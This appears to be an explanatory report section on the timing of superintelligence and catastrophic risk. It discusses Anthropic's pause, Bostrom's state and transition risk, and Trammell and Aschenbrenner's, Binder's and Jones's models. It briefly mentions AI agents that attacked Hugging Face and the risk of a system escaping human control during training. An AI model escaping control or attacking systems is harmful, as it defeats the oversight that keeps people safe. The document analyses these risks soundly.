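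Anthropic is using the six-week pause to move engineers from improving abilities to security, monitoring and similar work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens had already moved and that the company was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. However, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay. If they do, and pre-training starts in January, the next model will arrive less than six weeks late.

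Money affects how long a company can afford to wait. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale shortly before the announcement, while OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. He wanted companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. A rule like that could have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

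Amodei's legal speed limits and OpenAI's proposal resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before it passes each threshold. But a regulator would first need a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level. Amodei also wants independent experts to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These experts could help a regulator check what a company reports, and they could judge whether the company has learned enough to end a pause. Anthropic will make that decision itself in January, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough.

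## Whether faster progress raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. A delay like Anthropic's gives engineers time to make a dangerous technology safer, but it also leaves everyone exposed for longer to existing dangers, such as nuclear war, that better technology might reduce.

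### Bostrom's lever

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a lever that speeds up society's large-scale development, including its technology and politics, but leaves daily life at its usual pace. He calls it a "macro-structural development accelerator". Pulling it would not change how long people live, but they would see more inventions and upheavals in a lifetime. Bostrom asks whether somebody who cares equally about present and future people should pull the lever.

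Bostrom's answer depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition, just as a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet is more likely to be shot the longer he stays there. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from a single change to a new condition. Running across a minefield twice as fast, for example, doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks the creation of superintelligence could pose a transition risk if it happened quickly, because the outcome would depend mainly on how well people had prepared.

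State risk, the risk that builds up the longer society stays in a vulnerable condition, is a reason to speed up progress if a safer era lies ahead. But Bostrom thinks state risk is low at present. If technology stayed as it was, he would expect a catastrophe within ten years to be very unlikely, so a ten-year delay would add little state risk and could leave people much better prepared.

Extra years help most if people have to learn from experience. For example, if a new weapon will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, developing it more slowly gives countries more time to learn to live in peace first. Controlling superintelligence may depend more on insight than on experience. If progress is faster only because researchers are cleverer, they may make as many safety discoveries before superintelligence arrives as they would have made with slower progress.

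*Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's low estimate of state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so some step between a star's formation and a civilisation's spread through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a takeover by AI, because such an AI could also spread through space, and astronomers might see it. Other dangers, including ones that come before advanced AI, could then be worse than Bostrom thinks. But the hard step may be behind us, such as the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations isn't evidence about present dangers.

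### Crossing a dangerous range faster

Bostrom made the case for escaping state risk in words. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the mathematics. They start with the hazard rate, δ, the chance of catastrophe per year. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving is S:

X = ∫ δ dt, and S = e^(−X)

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 82 per cent when the risk lasts 20 years and 90 per cent when it lasts only ten.

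Now suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The time people spend at each level is one divided by the speed at which technology advances there, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as Ȧ. They can therefore add up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Faster progress makes Ȧ larger, so each level adds less risk. The table gives an example with three stages, after which the hazard disappears.

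| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at normal speed | Cumulative risk added | Years at double speed | Cumulative risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Dangerous | 2% | 10 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Safer | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 30 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.15 |

The chance of survival is 74 per cent at normal speed and 86 per cent at double speed. But the chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is higher at double speed, at 12 per cent compared with 5 per cent, because people would already have been through the dangerous stage. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. In slides for a January talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be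 a reason to slow technology down.

The result also requires people to both enter and leave the dangerous stage sooner. If they enter it five years early but leave on the original date, they spend 15 years there. Cumulative risk rises from 0.30 to 0.375, and the chance of survival falls to 69 per cent. This could happen if AI arrived early but the technology to make it safe did not.

State risk accumulates even if technology stops advancing. If technology stopped at a level with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass one half after about 693 years and keep rising towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

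If the hazard never falls far enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary burst of progress then won't prevent catastrophe but may bring it forward, as in Ord's case where the timing of the end depends on progress. A permanent increase in the speed of progress can sometimes make survival possible by making cumulative risk finite.

### Richer societies and safety

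The hazard may fall because people choose to spend more on safety. Someone who struggles to buy food may accept a dangerous job, while someone with plenty of money may give up a lot of it to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that societies could behave similarly. A poor society adopts risky technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and it has a more valuable future to protect. Risk would then rise before falling, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality did the same as countries developed.

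In their model, people consume a share x of what technology lets them produce and give up the rest for safety. They might pay to detect new diseases, for example, or ban a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ sets the general level of danger, α is how strongly the hazard rises with technology, and β is how strongly it falls when people give up consumption. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles and people consume everything it produces, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption at the old level and spend the extra output on safety, the hazard halves.

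Survival in this model depends on two conditions:

- β has to be greater than α. Otherwise people can't reduce the hazard even if they spend all the gains from new technology on safety, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.
- Extra consumption has to lose value quickly as people get richer. The model measures this with γ, which has to be above 1. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 1.5, the value falls by about 65 per cent.

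The best policy balances the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more against the danger it adds. If γ is 1.5 and people are already very rich, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the value of another 1 per cent. The value of the future stays almost the same, so people accept only half as much hazard. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite.

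Another benefit of faster growth is that people who expect to be much richer soon have more to lose in a catastrophe, so it can be worth spending more on safety even before they get richer.

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years in which the hazard is low. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some values to make the curve easy to see.

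They also assume that a single planner sets the best policy for the whole world. The planner can be impatient but has to count the benefits of safety to everyone. A real government pays for its own safety measures while other countries share the benefit. With the simulation's values, a planner who gave the future only a fifth of its proper weight would accept roughly 3.6 times as much hazard once spending on safety had begun. The hazard would still eventually fall at the same rate, so a consistent bias of this kind would make the dangerous period worse without making it permanent.

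### When AI moves ahead of its safeguards

So far, everything that affects the hazard has either moved forward together or responded immediately to new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where safety keeps to its own timetable and faster progress is disastrous. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time:

δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). Cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. Humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving when k is 0.5, which gives a cumulative risk of 2, and no chance when k is 1.5. The hazard falls over time in both cases, but with faster technology it falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that faster progress can make catastrophe certain where survival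 had been possible.

An early arrival of AI resembles this example because many of the things that could make AI safe don't arrive early with it. Suppose that advanced AI would pose a hazard of 2 per cent a year if it existed in 2030, and that better laws, more inspectors and new ways of checking AI systems halve this hazard every five years, whether or not advanced AI exists yet. By 2040 the hazard would be 0.5 per cent a year. The total chance of an AI catastrophe would then be about 13.4 per cent if AI arrives in 2030 and 3.5 per cent if it arrives in 2040. Even if the early AI immediately ended some other hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, avoiding that hazard for ten years would offset only about a tenth of the extra risk.

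But if nobody can start on these improvements until advanced AI exists, the hazard from AI begins at 2 per cent and halves every five years after arrival, whichever date it arrives. Waiting until 2040 then doesn't make AI safer, and people face the other hazard for ten more years, so the earlier date is slightly better. Reality probably lies between these two cases. OpenAI found some weaknesses only by having capable agents attack its systems, but those agents couldn't have done other safety work, such as hiring inspectors or passing laws.

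A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the case for faster growth may fail if risk is low now but will be very high when AGI arrives. In the simplest version of the model, however, a higher peak in risk is an even stronger reason to get past it quickly. The objection is stronger if people can lower the peak before they reach it, which the commenter would like them to do by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without necessarily slowing growth.

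### When the danger comes from the transition

If the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, faster progress does not by itself change the total risk. Suppose researchers will run 20 experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all of them is 82 per cent, whether the experiments take 20 years or ten. But if researchers in a hurry make mistakes that raise the risk of each experiment to 1.5 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 74 per cent.

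Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard rises with that speed. If people don't change their safety measures, doubling the speed multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The table starts from a cumulative risk of 0.20, which means an 82 per cent chance of survival.

| ζ | What it means | Cumulative risk at double speed | Chance of survival |
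|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level of technology matters | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | Speed adds some danger | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 | Each experiment is equally dangerous at any speed | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1.5 | Haste makes each experiment more dangerous | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | Each experiment is twice as dangerous at double speed | 0.40 | 67% |

For AI, ζ could be above 1 if racing companies skip tests they would otherwise have run. It could be lower if several projects share what they learn about safety. Nobody has measured it, and it may differ between dangers from AI. A system that escapes human control during training is mainly a transition risk, while criminals' continuing access to a model that can design weapons is a state risk.

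If people respond to faster progress by spending more on safety, it can reduce cumulative risk even when ζ is above 1. Once such spending has begun, a brief increase in speed lowers the risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model if:

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

The limit is 5 instead of 1 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. This generous limit comes partly from assuming that one safety measure can cover all simultaneous experiments. Testing waste water for new viruses works this way, since it costs the same whether one laboratory or two could cause an outbreak, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Expert testing of AI models is probably more like the equipment, because people busy with one model can't test another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't consider this part of their work a thorough study of transition risk.

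Stopping progress altogether would avoid transition risk completely, because nobody would run the remaining experiments. Slowing progress avoids it only if that progress eventually stops or the extra time makes the experiments safer. Slowing progress would also prolong any state risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological growth isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

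A simple example shows how such a rate can exist. Suppose the world must cross a dangerous range in T years. Existing dangers add 0.002 to cumulative risk each year, and haste adds a total of 0.8/T. Crossing in 20 years gives the lowest cumulative risk, 0.08, while crossing in either 10 or 40 years gives 0.10. A society that planned to take 40 years could therefore lower its risk by speeding up, and one that planned to take 10 could do so by slowing down. The 2025 conclusion concerns technology in general, so even a high safest rate wouldn't imply that AI should arrive before other technologies.

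### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, among others, thought humanity might be passing through a uniquely dangerous "time of perils" and could become much safer if it survived. The case for faster progress depends on this idea, because progress can't bring safety sooner if the risk stays high forever.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will end. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) shows that reducing risk now achieves much less if the danger persists. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century would raise that to only five, since the danger would return in the next.

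According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for a temporary time of perils, but he objects to the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. In that model, consumption causes the risk, so a rich society can become safer by consuming less and spending more on protection. Thorstad replies that the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology, and that growing richer gives no strong reason to expect those dangers to shrink.

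Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids this criticism because technology itself raises the hazard in it. Their answer assumes, without proof, that β is greater than α, so that spending on safety can more than keep up with new dangers. This might be true of pandemics, if better vaccines and detection can outpace engineered viruses, but false for a weapon against which no defence works. Even in the 2020 draft, catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth added a lot of risk and research soon ran out of useful ideas.

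The evidence that γ is above 1 is mixed as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate and cite several papers in support. But one of those papers, Raj Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), reports an average estimate of 0.71 from studies of how working hours respond to pay. A value that low would make long-run survival impossible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

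Pollution offers a rough historical comparison. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), found that many kinds of air and water pollution rose as poor countries grew and fell once they were richer. But much of that pollution harmed people in the country that produced it. Most of the harm from one country's carbon dioxide falls on other countries, and global emissions were still rising in 2024. A catastrophe that threatens everyone is more like carbon dioxide, so wealth alone may not lead governments to spend enough to prevent it.

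### Protective technologies first

If safeguards don't keep up with dangerous technologies on their own, people could try to develop the safeguards sooner. Nielsen (2024) describes differential technological development as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. For example, a government could pay for vaccines and ways to detect new diseases while discouraging research that makes viruses easier to engineer.

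In the example where AI's hazard halves every five years, suppose new research made it halve every two and a half years from 2030 onwards. The cumulative risk from AI arriving in 2030 would fall from 0.144 to 0.072. This is still twice the risk from AI arriving in 2040 with safeguards improving at the old rate, but the benefits would come ten years sooner.

Scientists often object that holding back a feasible technology is pointless because somebody will develop it sooner or later. Bostrom answers that who develops it, when, and under what circumstances still matters. He also notes that researchers rarely use this argument against increases in their own funding, even though extra money would be just as pointless if a rival would make the same discoveries anyway.

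A harder problem is that work on a safer technology may lead to a more dangerous one. Bostrom discusses whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software. Some people hope it would be safer than other AI because the copy would have human values. But scientists working toward emulation might first learn enough to build AI that uses some of the brain's methods without its values.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful. Researchers motivated partly by safety developed a method for training AI on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, whose popularity brought more money into AI. Faster chips have mixed effects too. They help people communicate and do research, but *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom considers them harmful on balance, partly because more computing power lets developers build powerful AI with less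 understanding of it.

Safety work may take longer than other AI work. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI. If he is right, safety work could fall behind even if it received the same extra money as work on unsafe AGI.

It may even be unclear which technology is protective. Bostrom argues that superintelligence, if it went well, could reduce the danger from advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), but that nanotechnology wouldn't reduce the danger from superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity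 has to survive both dangers, and its chance of doing so is 72 per cent.

This favours getting superintelligence early only if the risk from superintelligence itself doesn't fall much in the meantime. Bostrom thinks it would probably fall significantly over several decades, as researchers learned how to control such systems. In the example, if waiting cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, humanity would have an 85.5 per cent chance of surviving first nanotechnology and then superintelligence. Waiting would be the better choice whenever it brought that risk below about 11 per cent.

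## Models of the best time to launch

Comparing two orders of events can show that waiting is better, but not how long to wait. In several models, a decision-maker can choose any date to launch superintelligence, which here means using it in the world at large, not just building it. In most of these models, the decision-maker weighs the transition risk of launching against the state risk of waiting.

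### Whose survival counts

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) uses only three quantities. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent. P is the chance that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and s is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces P. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all danger.

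Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of s × P. It also costs h × (1 − P), because a catastrophe in the meantime destroys a future that a successful launch would have secured. The benefit and the cost are equal when:

P = h / (h + s)

The best time to launch is when P falls to this level. If h is 0.1 per cent a year, s is 10 per cent, and launching today would carry a 10 per cent risk, the risk falls to the best level for launching, about 1 per cent, in 23 years. Waiting until then gives humanity a nearly 97 per cent chance of survival, compared with 90 per cent if it launches today.

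An individual faces a much higher hazard than humanity does. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, and using that rate for h raises the acceptable launch risk to 20 per cent. The launch risk today is 10 per cent, so this person should want superintelligence immediately. If the launch were 23 years away, they would have a 56 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

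| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk is | Wait if the risk is now 10% | Wait if it is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |
| A government's, if it fears a war | 1% | 9% | 1 year | 17 years |
| A person's with 40 years to live | 2.5% | 20% | None | 9 years |
| A person's with 5 years to live | 20% | 67% | None | None |

The AI and the safety work are the same in every row, so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree by decades about the best date. Binder also worries that sharing safety techniques could backfire. If a new technique cut the launch risk from 30 to 15 per cent, someone who cares only about their own lifetime and had been holding back might now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 per cent.

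### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-link model, studied how much extinction risk people should accept to get richer. His work began as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose result surprised him, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*.

In the simpler of two models in Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People can stop at any time and keep the consumption they have reached. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

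g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, roughly what it would be if a year of life were worth $250,000 and the average person consumed $40,000 a year. If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI at first adds 10 per cent of a year's consumption and brings an expected loss of 6 per cent (1 per cent times 6), so people should go ahead. But v rises as they get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

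How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table includes γ = 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption by then, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but with γ at 2 they should stop within five years. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss from another year of use is 12 per cent from the beginning, and people should never use the AI, whatever γ is.

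If γ is above 1, extra consumption can do only a limited amount of good. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth more valuable than it is today, so it would not justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14 per cent.

Jones's second model also allows AI to reduce mortality. A simplified version that counts only people now alive shows how much this matters. In this version, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, then raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Everyone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which AI may halve, and people discount the future by a further 1 per cent a year.

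| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does as people get richer, so people who would risk almost nothing for more money might risk a great deal to live longer. The case for accepting high risks therefore depends mostly on medical advances, and it is weak if AI makes people rich without helping them live much longer.

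Neither of Jones's models lets people make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this possibility, along with growth that continues without AI. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code behind his table of the best pauses. The code had compared each pause only with others of similar length, so it could stop after finding that a one-year pause was worse than none, even if a ten-year pause would be better than either. The corrected code found that pausing was best in some of these cases.

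### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

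He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. With it, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and can expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

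This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom told readers that he didn't mean a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The calculation shows only that a launch could raise average life expectancy even if the risk were very high. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much to someone as the fortieth.

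It also leaves out the option of waiting. When safety work gradually reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's rule with ordinary mortality as the hazard. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

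| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it barely improves, waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

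Discounting the future greatly lowers the acceptable risk, because most of the extra 1,400 years are a long way off. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. But discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

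Bostrom then assumes that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. With his central value, someone would refuse an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying at once, but would accept if the chance of doubling it were just over 60 per cent. Together with 3 per cent discounting and life twice as good after the launch, this assumption makes the best wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7 if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The risk at launch would still be about 21 per cent.

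### Arriving early and then pausing

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time until superintelligence exists from any pause before its launch. He expects safety work to go fastest just after superintelligence arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years before superintelligence arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent for the five years after that.

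If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 39 per cent by the time superintelligence arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 20 per cent. At the earlier rate of 5 per cent a year, that second reduction would take more than 12 years.

This is why Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could have superintelligence now instead of in five years, the best plan in his model is to get it now and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The table compares this plan with the alternatives.

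| Superintelligence exists | Risk if the launch is immediate | Risk after a 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 26% |
| In five years | 39% | 20% |

Even with the pause, the early arrival of AI adds six percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's calculation, launching five years sooner is worth that added risk. But if developers hurry and the pause never happens, the risk is 50 per cent, higher than if they had taken their time and then launched without a pause.

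Competition makes this failure plausible. Bostrom says that any company's lead is only a few months, so a leading company might not be able to pause for 1.3 years without others overtaking it. A pause of about four months would reduce the risk only from 50 to 35 per cent. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, and OpenAI's tests during its September pause are only weak evidence that researchers could nearly halve the danger from superintelligence in 1.3 years.

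The best length for the pause also depends on death rates during it. If new medicine had already cut them sharply, people could wait longer. If AI had made wars or new diseases more likely, more people would die during the wait. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need trials and take years to reach most of the world.

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it each time safety work has reduced the risk by a further 20 per cent. A system with an 80 per cent risk of causing catastrophe fails 80 per cent of its tests, and one with a 5 per cent risk fails 5 per cent. If both were equally likely beforehand, one pass raises the chance that the system is the safer one from 50 to 83 per cent. But if the possible risks are 10 and 20 per cent, a pass raises that chance only to 53 per cent.

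Testing lets developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Tests are useful only if bad results can stop a launch, which may be difficult when a competitor is close behind.

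### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom's formula gives different launch dates for people of different ages. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

Sick people are in a similar position to old people. Poor people may have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He argues that if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier still.

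Other ideas of fairness favour waiting. On one view, dying at 30 is a tragedy but living far beyond 70 adds little, so the young have the most to lose from a risky launch. Bostrom replies that people may place little value on extreme old age only because it usually brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

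Concern for family probably doesn't settle whether an earlier or later launch is better, since a grandmother might accept a later one for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers.

The claim that poor people would gain more also depends on whether they would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, an immediate launch would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. But the other nine would gain no extra years and face the same risk of dying. Bostrom doesn't address most questions about how people would share the benefits, though the answers could reverse his claim about the poor.

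### How a pause can backfire

A pause may have effects that a model of dates leaves out. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If nobody listens to the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing the warnings.
- Badly designed rules may add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real dangers.
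- Work may move to secret projects, less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move it to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups.
- Calls for a pause may persuade governments that AI is strategically important and intensify their rivalry. If they do agree to pause, some may cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.
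- A pause may cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what they have.
- Campaigns may turn some supporters violent and divide the public. AI companies may respond by playing down the risks and cutting support for safety researchers.
- People may remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, including those from existing AI.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving and create an overhang, while people miss the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme case, anyone could eventually run superintelligence on a home computer.
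- Enforcing a pause may require an authority so powerful that it becomes totalitarian.
- A temporary pause may become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are. The dangers also depend on the kind of pause. He thinks it is relatively safe for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer and might favour military projects. A strict international ban would leave fewer places for development to continue, but could be harder to end.

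One reader called most of the list straw men and said that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that a pause in 2026 was unlikely to. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety work.

### Disputes over the assumptions

Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive has drawn the most criticism. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that the same reasoning could have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that counting only living people may be part of a more plausible ethical view, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He had also hoped to analyse the interests of future generations, but postponed this because the paper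 was already long.

Even a little concern for future people can delay the launch by years. Another reader suggested asking how long people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. By Bostrom's basic formula, people who care only about themselves should wait eight months, when the risk would be about 19 per cent. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait nearly 11 years, which would reduce the risk to about 6 per cent.

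Readers also objected to the 1,400-year lifespan. Bostrom admitted that he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk was high. The number matters much less once he discounts the future. With 3 per cent discounting, lengthening the lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion raises the acceptable risk in the simple choice only from 44 to 45 per cent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be about 15 per cent, so his conclusions still depend on superintelligence extending life substantially.

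Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Several commenters proposed spending more on research into ageing, or preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to launch later, but noted that very few people choose brain preservation and that research into ageing has been slow.

The models also assume a rate of safety progress, which nobody can yet measure. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, Bostrom's basic model favours launching now when that risk falls by 1 per cent a year, but waiting nine years when it falls by 10 per cent. The rate also depends on what people do. A company that neglects safety work could use its slow progress as a reason to launch immediately, when it might do better to hire more safety researchers. Houlden's version partly deals with this by letting people invest in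 safety.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argues that people care about much more than how long and how pleasantly they will live. He cares about future generations himself, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result. If he is right, Bostrom's model could favour a launch that most of the people it is meant to benefit would reject.

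Another commenter said that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better, and that most people already don't understand the technology they use.

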